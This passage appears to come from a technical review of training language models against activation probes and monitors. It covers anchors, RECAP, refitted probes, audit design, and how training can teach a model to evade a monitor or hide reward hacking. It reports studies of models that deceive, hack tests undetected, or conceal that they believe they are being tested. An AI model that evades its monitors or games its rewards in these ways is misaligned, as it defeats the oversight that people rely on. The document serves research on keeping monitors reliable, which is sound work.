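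The anchor pulls the gate toward the same number for every input, so it keeps the gate active but provides no signal about when it should act. In the two-input example, an anchor of weight 5 toward 0.5 would move the harmful input from 0.10 to 0.36 and the harmless one from 0.80 to 0.56. The gate's average would look better, but the harmless input would still score higher than the harmful one.

Gurgurov and colleagues trained two gates together without the anchor. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average product of the two gates' strengths rose from 0.08 to 0.46, and the share of cases in which both had the same sign fell from 71% to 39%. When the signs differ, one gate is pushing away from the attribute it is named for, so joint training made each gate's output a poorer guide to its named attribute. Yet the steering worked much better, with an average score of 82.5 across all nine models, compared with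 64.8 for gates trained separately and 78.3 when the first gate was frozen and only the second was trained.

Joint training on Llama 3.1 8B scored 83.2 when it started from the separately trained gates and 72.1 when it started from random weights. Unlike an anchor, a good starting point adds no penalty for moving away from it later.

### How far an anchor carries to other prompts

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, measured how well an anchor on one set of prompts works on others. Subliminal learning occurs when a model picks up a preference from data that never mentions it. In their main example, a teacher model told to love owls writes lists of numbers, and a student trained on those lists starts naming owls as its favourite animal.

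Their monitor doesn't read activations. It asks a fixed set of questions, each with prewritten answers that do or don't show the trait, and records the average log-probability per token that the model gives each answer. A fixed list of weights turns these log-probabilities into one number, and the drift δ is the change in that number since before training. The loss leaves small drifts alone and penalises larger ones:

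L = L_text + μ·[max(0, δ − τ)² + max(0, −τ − δ)²]

The tolerance τ is one standard error, estimated from how much the original model's result varies between questions. This output anchor restricts change in only one direction, whereas a KL penalty restricts it in all directions.

To test carry-over, the researchers wrote three differently worded sets of questions, anchored the student on one set at a time, and measured drift on all three. The figures are averages over three runs. The original model named owls 1.1% of the time.

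| Training | Drift on set A | Drift on set B | Drift on set C | Owl preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No anchor | 8.323 | 8.105 | 6.682 | 15.4% |
| Anchor on A | 0.005 | 0.363 | 1.122 | 2.0% |
| Anchor on B | −0.132 | 0.021 | 0.868 | 1.0% |
| Anchor on C | 0.004 | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.9% |

With the anchor on A, about 4% of the original drift on B and 17% of the drift on C remained. The anchor on C prevented almost all drift on A and B, so how well an anchor carries over between two sets can depend on which of them it is placed on. All three sets used the same animals as answers, so this tests carry-over to new wording, not to new subject matter. The drift directions from the three sets also matched well for owls, tigers and whales, but only partly for cats and not reliably for dogs. Where the directions from two sets differ, there is little reason to expect an anchor on one to prevent drift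 on the other.

A control experiment shows why good behaviour is weak evidence that an anchor held the right quantity. Liu, Dong and colleagues anchored the student to a probe built with shuffled animal labels. Owl preference fell to 2.6%, nearly as low as with the correct probe, but drift on set A was still 1.9. Anchoring a random direction at a right angle to the owl direction had much less effect, leaving a preference of 13.0% and a drift of 3.8.

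In a second test, where the hidden trait was giving malicious answers, the narrow anchor reduced accuracy less than a KL penalty did. On Qwen2.5-7B, it lowered the rate of such answers from 29.6% to 6.5% with no measurable loss of accuracy on the number task. A KL penalty strong enough to bring the rate below 6.5% lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points. In the animal experiments on Llama, however, the anchor lowered accuracy by about 4 points. The researchers list adaptive evasion and longer training as open problems, and their results don't show whether a probe on activations would have stayed accurate.

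### Training a model to keep content readable

The anchors above try to stop something from moving. RECAP, Dingeto's method, lets activations move but gives the model an extra target, which is to keep chosen content readable. Small linear classifiers, called heads, read one layer while the model trains and predict facts that the developer already knows. The model and the heads together minimise

L = L_text + μ·L_heads(h, y)

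where h is the activation and y the known facts. RECAP lets the gradient of the head loss into the model on purpose, because that gradient is what makes the model store the content where a linear classifier can read it. Training against a probe pushes harmful content toward a false label, while RECAP pushes the model to represent the true one.

Dingeto tested the method by training Pythia-160M, a small open language model, on another 500 million tokens. The heads predicted whether each of K common words had appeared in the recent text, and which word stood eight tokens back. Because a head can adapt together with the model, Dingeto measured readability only with fresh probes. Dingeto also measured the increase in next-token loss on held-out text, in nats, the unit of a natural logarithm. An increase of 0.010 nats means the typical probability of the correct token is about 1% lower, and an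 increase of 0.20 nats means it is about 18% lower.

| Number of words K | Head loss | Weight μ | Cost in nats | AUROC of fresh probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (comparison model) | – | – | – | 0.77–0.80 |
| 8 | Plain | 1.0 | 0.047 | 1.00 |
| 64 | Plain | 1.0 | 0.064 | 0.95–0.97 |
| 64 | Balanced | 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.97–0.99 |
| 512 | Balanced | 1.0 | 0.14–0.20 | 0.97–0.99 |

The 0.010 nat increase in loss is an average over three runs. Its 95% interval runs from −0.015 to 0.034, so the true increase may be zero. In the artificial-story models, where the content was simpler, the increase was 0.001 nats.

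With 512 words and the plain loss, the heads' training loss fell, but newly trained probes could read nothing extra. Most of the words were rare, so a head could do well by always predicting "absent". If a word appears in 1% of passages, a head that gives it a 1% chance every time has an average loss of only 0.056, compared with 0.69 for guessing at even odds. Dingeto fixed this by weighting each positive example by the inverse of how often the word appears, up to a factor of 100. A constant answer then scores badly, so the heads have to tell the passages apart. A harmfulness head trained on ordinary traffic would have the same problem, since nearly all of its examples would be harmless.

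The gain didn't extend to words that the heads had never predicted. For those words, a monitor on the RECAP model ranked true claims above false ones with an AUROC of 0.66, compared with 0.70 on the ordinary model. The gain also fades when the developer removes the heads, as the earlier fine-tuning results showed. Applying the head loss at every tenth step preserved much of the gain. After 2,000 steps of this training, fresh probes for the chosen words had AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.90 on two groups of words, compared with 0.79 and 0.81 with no head loss.

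Fel and colleagues describe three ways in which training can make a probe fail: the concept moves to another direction, disappears from the layer, or survives in a form that a linear probe can't read. RECAP should counter the last two, because it requires the content to remain linearly readable. The direction can still move, because the heads can adapt to the change, so a probe fitted earlier may need refitting. RECAP also doesn't make the model use the content it stores. When Dingeto replaced the activations that held the chosen content, the model's behaviour barely changed, so a model could keep a fact readable and still base its answer on something else.

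### Why a model's own reconstruction is a bad target

As described earlier, Dingeto's models lost content when training pulled their activations toward versions rebuilt from text descriptions.

Suppose an activation is (a, b) and its description conveys only a, so the reconstruction is (a, 0). The squared distance between them is b². This loss updates only the model, so training can't lower the distance by improving the description, but it can lower it by shrinking b. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies b by 0.8, leaving about a tenth of it after ten steps. The activation then matches its reconstruction almost perfectly because it has lost whatever b recorded. If b was the only trace of harmfulness in that layer, no refitted probe could recover it once it was gone.

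An anchor to a stored activation (a₀, b₀) doesn't have this flaw, because shrinking b would increase the penalty. External facts also work because, like the stored activation, they stay fixed when the model discards information, whereas a reconstruction changes along with the activation it is meant to check.

### Choosing the weight

Developers should choose the weight by how well the monitor works, but they often tune it on something else. Gurgurov and colleagues chose theirs by steering performance, which was their goal. When a harmfulness anchor's labels conflict with the main loss, a developer who picked the weight by the main loss alone would tend to choose zero. A better test is detection at a fixed threshold, on labelled prompts that are in neither the training data nor the reference set.

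The penalty's settings matter less when the penalty is easy to satisfy. In the owl experiment, weights from 0.01 to 0.20 all kept drift near zero and owl preference at or below about 2%, and doubling or halving the tolerance made no clear difference. Results in the malicious-answer test were far more sensitive to the weight of the KL penalty. Raising it from 0.5 to 2 lowered malicious answers from 26.3% to 9.9%, but also lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 91.1%. The results of lie-detector training also depended on KL strength, especially when the detector missed many lies.

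When a target is poorly designed, the weight can seem to be at fault. With 64 words and the plain head loss, lowering the weight μ from 1.0 to 0.3 reduced the score of fresh probes for word presence to about 0.80, no better than in the comparison model. With the balanced loss, a weight of 0.1 was enough for a score of 0.97 or more. For the heads that predicted which word stood eight tokens back, that content stayed readable even at a weight of 0.03, with no detectable harm to the model. These sweeps used one run per setting, so the estimates of harm are rough.

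A developer can also set a tolerance and adjust the penalty weight to meet it, raising the weight when the measured violation exceeds the tolerance and lowering it when the violation is below the tolerance. The developer then chooses a limit they can justify, such as a maximum change of 0.05 in any reference score, instead of an abstract weight. This method still controls only the inputs and quantities that the developer measures.

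### References that preserve an early mistake

Every anchor except the labelled loss pulls toward some earlier state, including any errors in it. If the original gate scored a harmful prompt at 0.05, a score anchor will hold the score near that wrong value. Suppose the main loss has no effect on this prompt and only the label, with weight 0.2, raises the score. Without an anchor, the score would rise to 1. With an anchor of weight 5 toward 0.05, it stops at 0.17, and the gate continues to miss the prompt. Output anchors can likewise preserve bad behaviour, as with the dishonest reference models in the lie-detector experiments.

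The developer can reduce this risk by checking reference scores against labels and anchoring only where they agree. The other labelled prompts should use only the label loss. An anchor can also be one-sided, penalising a harmful prompt's score for falling below its reference but not for rising above it. Both remedies need labels, and anchoring on unlabelled prompts will preserve whatever mistakes the first monitor made on them.

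Moving the reference forward after each update corrects old mistakes only if someone audits the new scores. Otherwise it lets small changes add up. If each update may lower a harmful prompt's score by 0.05, ten updates can take it from 0.95 to 0.45 without breaking the limit. The owl and malicious-answer experiments show how weak early signals can accumulate in this way. At the start of training, the correlation between a training example's bias toward the trait and the drift it caused in one step was at most 0.27. Across groups of examples trained for 200 steps, the correlation between average bias and total drift was 0.77 to 0.85. Liu, Dong and colleagues kept their reference at the original model throughout, so the penalty applied to the total change from that model.

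## When mutual adaptation weakens oversight

Refitting, anchoring and frozen copies are ways to train a model alongside a monitor, or on its score, without ruining the monitor. Some researchers think developers should use monitors only to check finished models, because training on a monitor could leave overseers unable to see what the model is doing. Others answer that the damage depends on the set-up and that experiments can measure it.

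### The argument for never training on a monitor

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, gave the strictest version of the objection in his March 2025 post *The Most Forbidden Technique*. He argued that a developer may train a model on its final output, but never on the method that produced it or the technique used to inspect that method. Overseers use that technique to discover misbehaviour, so training on it teaches the model to defeat it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, had made the same point in 2022: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, quotes both passages and agrees with them about straightforward training of language models.

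Yudkowsky's fuller wording is more moderate, saying that such training optimises partly for better thoughts and partly for bad thoughts that are harder to detect. The proportions could differ between methods. To justify "never", Mowshowitz needs a further premise, either that the second effect always outweighs the first or that losing the monitor always does more harm than the better behaviour does good. Most of the later dispute is about this premise.

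*The Story So Far* (2026), an explainer on interpretability, describes how training a model against a probe could make the probe less reliable. Suppose a developer penalises the model when a probe detects the concept "cat", while still rewarding it for predicting text. The model predicts text about cats better if it can represent cats, so training moves the concept to a direction that the probe doesn't read. If the penalty is added after the main training, the model may reach the same predictions through related concepts, such as cats as a metaphor. Suppressing those as well damages everything else that relies on them.

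The explainer also reports that when Anthropic blocked internal features for security risks and unsafe code in its Mythos model, the model acted more aggressively. It had apparently been using those features to recognise risky actions and hold back. Anthropic blocked the features directly instead of training against them, but a training penalty on a "security risk" probe could do the same harm, because a model also represents a danger when it is avoiding it.

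The cat example depends on the concept being useful for the main objective. This is often true, but Mowshowitz's rule doesn't require it, and it wasn't true in the main experiments on refitted probes, where the loss didn't reward harmful answers.

### The argument for testing it

Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, replies that all training optimises some stand-in for good behaviour. Developers already train on outputs, and Nanda sees no fundamental reason why training on outputs should be safe but training on internals forbidden. Some goals may be easier to specify through internals, such as getting a model to behave well for the right reasons and not only because it has recognised a test. Nanda defends the research but doesn't claim to know whether using its results in the strongest models would be good on balance.

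Nanda thinks the strongest objection is that interpretability should serve as a test set, used only to audit a finished model. Part of the reply is that nobody has shown interpretability to be a good test set: "We don't have lie detectors that I trust." That was a fair point in February 2026, but it is weaker now because developers rely on monitors of internal activity, which are worth protecting even if they are imperfect. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of its internal monitoring, and Anthropic also runs monitors based on internal activity in production.

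A comment under Nanda's post states the test-set objection more sharply. A developer who trains on behaviour can still check the written reasoning, and one who trains on the reasoning can still check the activations. A developer who trains on activations has no earlier stage left to check, so if the probe detects nothing, the activations could have become unreadable. A reply points out that "internals" covers many tools, so if linear probes stop working, non-linear probes or probes for other concepts may still work.

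Keeping a monitor out of training doesn't guarantee that it stays independent. When Wong and colleagues trained against one judge of the model's text, three judges outside the training also lost about a third of their accuracy. One broken monitor still doesn't imply that all are broken, so the developer needs evidence about the particular monitors in use.

### Why a good probe may not stay good

*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, a post from March 2026, argues that methods differ widely in how much misbehaviour they remove for each bit of interpretability lost. Reward hacking, for example, involves computation spread through the whole model, while a linear probe reads a single direction. If the gradient passes through the probe, training can change that direction much more easily than the behaviour. The harm therefore depends partly on how closely the probe's reading is tied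 to the computation behind the behaviour. A direction that the model needs for cheating is harder to shift than one that merely accompanies cheating, because losing the needed direction would make the model worse at cheating.

The post argues that an accurate probe should do much better when it is used as a reward. Suppose a model writes 32 programs, 16 of which cheat, and the probe flags 15 of the cheats and nothing else. Of the 17 unflagged programs, 16 are honest, so training mostly reinforces honesty. The post acknowledges that this argument probably fails for a superintelligence that reasons about how to subvert the probe.

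It can also fail much earlier if an undetected cheat earns more than an honest answer. Suppose each round of training multiplies the share of each kind of answer by e^(r/2), where r is its reward, and then rescales the shares to add up to one. If an honest program and an undetected cheat both earn 1, the ratio stays at one undetected cheat for every 16 honest programs. If the undetected cheat earns 2, that ratio grows by a factor of 1.65 per round, and undetected cheats outnumber honest programs after six rounds.

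In this sketch, a probe that misses only one cheat in a thousand delays the crossover to the fourteenth round but doesn't prevent it. In practice, better accuracy can prevent it, because training can't reinforce an answer that the model never writes. With the better probe, a run of 1,600 programs, half of them cheats, would contain 0.8 undetected cheats on average, so many runs would have none to reinforce. A KL penalty can also stop the growth before the crossover.

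Nanda makes the related point that gradient descent tends to take the easiest route. If breaking the monitor is the only way to do well, the monitor has to be very robust. But if the model can also do well by behaving as the developer wants, the monitor only has to be harder to break than the good behaviour is to learn.

### Separating what the model believes from what it wants

Byrnes's conditional defence concerns a different kind of system, modelled on the human brain. People react to the belief that a friend is suffering, even when the friend is far away, so the brain's reward signal seems to depend on the brain's model of the world. Byrnes calls this a form of interpretability in the training loop, and asks why it doesn't destroy itself in the way Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz predict.

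The proposed answer is that the brain stores beliefs and desires separately and updates them in different ways. In Byrnes's simplified model, desires are a linear function that scores how good a thought or plan is. The interpretability system reads the beliefs and affects the reward. The reward updates the desires, but the beliefs are trained only on prediction, so no gradient from the reward makes them harder to read.

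On February 13, 2026, Byrnes added a correction. Suppose the system's beliefs already contain two plans for deceiving someone, one that sets off a deception probe and one that doesn't. The reward can't create the second plan, but if the system happens to carry it out, the reward will make the system more likely to repeat it. A plan that only partly avoids the probe could also earn some reward and lead, step by step, to plans that avoid it better.

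Of the four routes, the separation blocks those by which the reward changes the activations that the monitor reads, directly or through a gradient, but leaves selection by reward open. A frozen copy does much the same for a language model. Without one, any beliefs and desires a language model has are stored in the same weights, so any update can change both. A commenter on the post suggests sending updates from the monitor only to the parameters responsible for desires, but adds that such parameters may not exist.

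A comment on the March post ranks the options from worst to best: passing the gradient through the probe, using its score as a reward, computing that reward on a frozen copy, and separating beliefs from desires. The ranking is plausible as a guide to how well the monitor's readings will hold up, but it doesn't predict the model's behaviour. Cundy and Gleave used the second-best option, a reward computed on a frozen copy, and their models were mostly deceptive. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* used the worst, passing the gradient through the probe, and its models became much less harmful. Behaviour depended more on what the main objective rewarded than on which option was used.

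### Does repeated refitting make a model unreadable?

Nanda worries more about training against refitted probes than frozen ones. A model that evades a frozen probe has probably just moved the information, and a new probe can find it again. If the developer keeps training against the probe and refits it regularly, for example every 100 steps, moving the information no longer helps, so training may favour activations that no probe can read easily.

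A commenter on the post lists three possible results: the model may change its behaviour, move the information to where a refitted probe can still read it, or make it unreadable even to a refitted probe. The commenter sees no reason why a model that has moved the information would be likely to go on to make it unreadable. The reply is that refitting puts far more pressure on "the property of being probeable" and will eventually break it.

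After refitting, the second result no longer helps the model. Training pressure must then push it toward the first or the third, whichever is easier, as in Nanda's argument about the easiest route.

The September 2026 study, in which harmfulness stayed readable despite a refit after every step, is the best test so far because its frozen runs provide the right comparison. On Mistral, fresh probes reached an AUROC of 0.85 after training against a frozen polytope, 0.85 against an updated one and 0.84 against one retrained from scratch. With 250 examples per class, the standard error is nearly 0.02, so refitting did not make harmfulness measurably harder to read at the best layer.

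Only one result points in the direction Nanda expects. In the runs that retrained the probe from scratch, some later layers lost readability.

The study leaves much of the worry untested, for two reasons. First, it had many refits but few updates to the model. If the probe were refit every 100 steps, 50 refits would span 5,000 model updates, but these runs had only 50 updates. Second, the probe loss applied only to answers the model had just written, whereas the main fresh-probe test used answers from a public dataset. Training did not directly push the model to make harmfulness unreadable in that text, although the model uses the same weights for both. A stronger test would fit and score fresh probes on the trained model's own remaining harmful answers.

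*Toy model of activation obfuscation* supports Nanda's worry in the case of a network that needed the monitored feature. Refitting the monitor therefore seems risky mainly when the model can't lower the loss by behaving better.

Nanda's concern applies when a developer refits a probe and uses its scores to train the model. A developer who refits a probe only to keep up with ordinary drift, and never trains on its score, puts no pressure on the model to become unreadable.

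### What each audit can show

Developers can test a model and its monitor in several ways after training, but a good result on one test is weak evidence of good results on the others.

| Test | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh probe on supplied text | The activations distinguish the property in text the model reads | Whether the model's own violations look the same, and whether the deployed monitor works |
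| Fresh probe on the model's own labelled answers | The model's own violations are readable | Whether the deployed monitor reads them |
| Deployed monitor at its fixed threshold | The miss and false-alarm rates on those cases | Kinds of violation missing from the test |
| Held-out monitor | The improvement isn't specific to the monitor used in training | Blind spots that both monitors share |
| Independent check of behaviour | Whether the behaviour stopped on the tested tasks | Whether a monitor would catch it if it returned |

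The first two rows are easy to confuse. Suppose a model's activation is (2, 0) when it reads somebody else's lie and (−2, 0) when it reads a truthful answer. When it writes an answer itself, the activation is (−2, 1) for a lie and (−2, −1) for the truth. A fresh probe fitted on the supplied answers gets weights (1, 0) and separates them perfectly, but it gives the model's own lies and truthful answers the same logit, −2. A probe fitted on the model's own answers would get weights (0, 1) and separate those perfectly. The first audit therefore shows that the model can recognise a lie in supplied text, but not that the monitor could catch the model lying.

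The honesty results suggest that this gap is real. Even on the original Qwen, fresh probes fitted on instructed lies were much less accurate on MASK than on other instructed lies.

Developers need examples of the model's own violations to fit or test a probe on them, and these become harder to find as the model's behaviour improves. If 1% of answers are violations, a developer has to label about 3,000 answers to find 30. Even if the monitor catches all 30, its true miss rate could be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence. Searching only the answers the monitor flagged would be quicker, but every monitor would look perfect because the violations it missed would be left out.

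A fixed-threshold test detects the failure that AUROC missed in Shire and Kim's updates. A held-out monitor addresses the separate possibility that the model has adapted to one particular probe. This monitor has to be independent in the same way as Jethani and colleagues' evaluator, which was never trained on the choices it evaluated.

Behavioural checks don't depend on any monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) uses held-out unit tests, which check a program automatically and are hidden from the model during training. The starting model often wrote code that passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones, without revealing this in its written reasoning. A monitor that read the reasoning caught only 1.4% of these hacks, so the model would have looked almost honest if the monitor had been the only check.

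Further training for monitorability raised the share of hacks caught to 54.5%, with a false-positive rate of 20.1%. The full version of the method also raised the share of correct programs from 11.2% to 48.6%, mostly because the model wrote reasoning that it already knew how to turn into correct code. Evasion in written reasoning is therefore partly reversible, but the result doesn't show that evasion in activations is. Measuring the recovery required the hidden tests, and a hack that passed them would have counted as a correct solution.

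A single behavioural check can also be a misleading measure of how lasting an improvement is. The September study tried to undo its models' probe training by removing the direction in their activations associated with refusal. This changed their harmfulness scores by between −0.03 and +0.07, while the score of a conventionally trained Llama rose from 0.09 to 0.76. The probe-trained models looked far more robust on this test, but a few hundred harmless conversations undid their probe training and left the conventional model almost unchanged.

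### Conditions that raise the risk

The danger is greatest when the main objective rewards the behaviour that the monitor flags. Let R be the reward for an undetected violation, H the reward for an honest answer, and P the penalty for being flagged. If the monitor catches a share d of violations, a violation earns R − dP on average. A developer who measures d before training might set P high enough to make this average less than H. But a missed violation still earns R, so if R is greater than H, training favours the kinds of violation the monitor misses. As those become more common, d falls and the original calculation no longer holds. If R is no greater than H, training does not favour missed violations over honest answers.

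Training is more likely to find these violations when it explores widely. Reinforcement learning on the model's own answers can find a gap in the monitor that no fixed dataset covers, as Cundy and Gleave suspected it did in their experiments. More samples, longer runs and a weaker KL penalty all make this more likely.

Sparse labels weaken several protections at once. The main loss mostly determines what a co-trained gate learns, a refitted probe has few examples of the current model's behavior, and the auditor has too few known violations to measure the miss rate. The monitor could therefore be badly compromised without the developer having any evidence of it.

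If there is only one monitor, nothing else catches the violations it misses. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of violations before training. After the system is trained against the first monitor, most of the remaining violations are ones that monitor misses, so the second monitor's value depends on how many of those it catches. If the monitors' errors are independent, the second still catches 90% of these violations. If it misses 60% of what the first misses, it catches only 40%, even though it also missed just 10% of all violations before training.

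OpenAI follows its activation probes with a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, automated investigation and a human response, and also audits its internal traffic. Layers like these protect against a compromised probe only if the later ones check some of the cases the probe doesn't flag. The second classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers++* doesn't check any of those cases.

Anthropic doesn't treat its own internal monitors as sufficient. Lindsey wrote on December 3, 2026, that tools for translating a model's internal activity into text are forming the basis of monitors the company runs in production, but aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. When Anthropic used one such tool earlier, in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and they confirmed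 their findings with other methods. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) is similarly cautious about monitoring in general. It warns that researchers don't understand well how effective many of the new techniques are, and that some of the most useful could degrade as AI develops.

The last condition is using the same monitor to train the model and to audit it. Training lowers the monitor's score whether the model's behaviour improves or the model learns to evade the monitor, so auditors can't tell from the score which happened. This also makes the other conditions harder to notice.

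These conditions describe ordinary training, but people can also deliberately train a model to evade monitors.

### Separating training monitors from audit monitors

A monitor whose score influences training shouldn't also supply the evidence that training worked. The score can influence training through a loss, a reward, a label or the developer's choices, such as which version to keep. Suppose 20 versions of a model are equally good, and each one's audit score has a standard error of 0.05. The version with the best score will look, on average, about 0.09 better than it is. If the versions differ in how well they evade the monitor, choosing by the monitor's score will also favour the more evasive ones.

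An audit monitor should use different examples and a different source of labels from the training monitor, and preferably a different layer or type of classifier. The developer should fix the audit monitor's threshold before seeing the results and shouldn't use the monitor to choose checkpoints or settings. The developer can still refit it to follow drift.

The hard part is deciding what to do when it finds something. Training on the result turns the audit monitor into a training monitor, and the developer then needs a new one. Starting again without training on it preserves the monitor better, but it also selects for models that evade it, as a comment on the March post shows with a simple calculation. Suppose a training run gives an aligned model with probability 60%, a misaligned one that the monitor catches with probability 30%, and a misaligned one that it misses with probability 10%.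 A developer who discards every caught model and tries again will end up with an undetected misaligned one with probability

0.10 / (1 − 0.30) = 14%

This is much better than the 40% chance of a misaligned model without any monitor. It also gives supporters of training on internals a target, because training against the monitor does better only if it leaves less than a 14% chance of an undetected misaligned model. Nobody has measured either figure for a real system.

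Another comment on the post proposes using a probe for reward hacking to find which training tasks need fixing. If the probe's readings start to rise, the developer stops the run, looks for the tasks that the model has begun to exploit, fixes them and restarts from before the rise. This still selects for hacks that the probe misses, since they go uncorrected. But the model never earns a reward for avoiding the probe, and fixing the tasks removes the incentive for the hack.

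Repeating any of these approaches makes it riskier. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* compares this repetition to natural selection. Suppose each period of ordinary training creates ten bad habits, and the developer trains away the nine that the monitor catches. One hidden habit remains after the first cycle, and five remain after the fifth. Training on the monitor only once, near the end, gives hidden habits much less chance to accumulate.

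Under the same post's proposal, a company would have to run its evaluations on the version from before that last round and keep that version as widely available as the new one. This prevents the final round of training from affecting the evaluation, but most people will use a different model from the one tested. The last round can also introduce faults, such as the disrupted text in the September study, so the new version needs its own tests, with monitors that were not used to train it.
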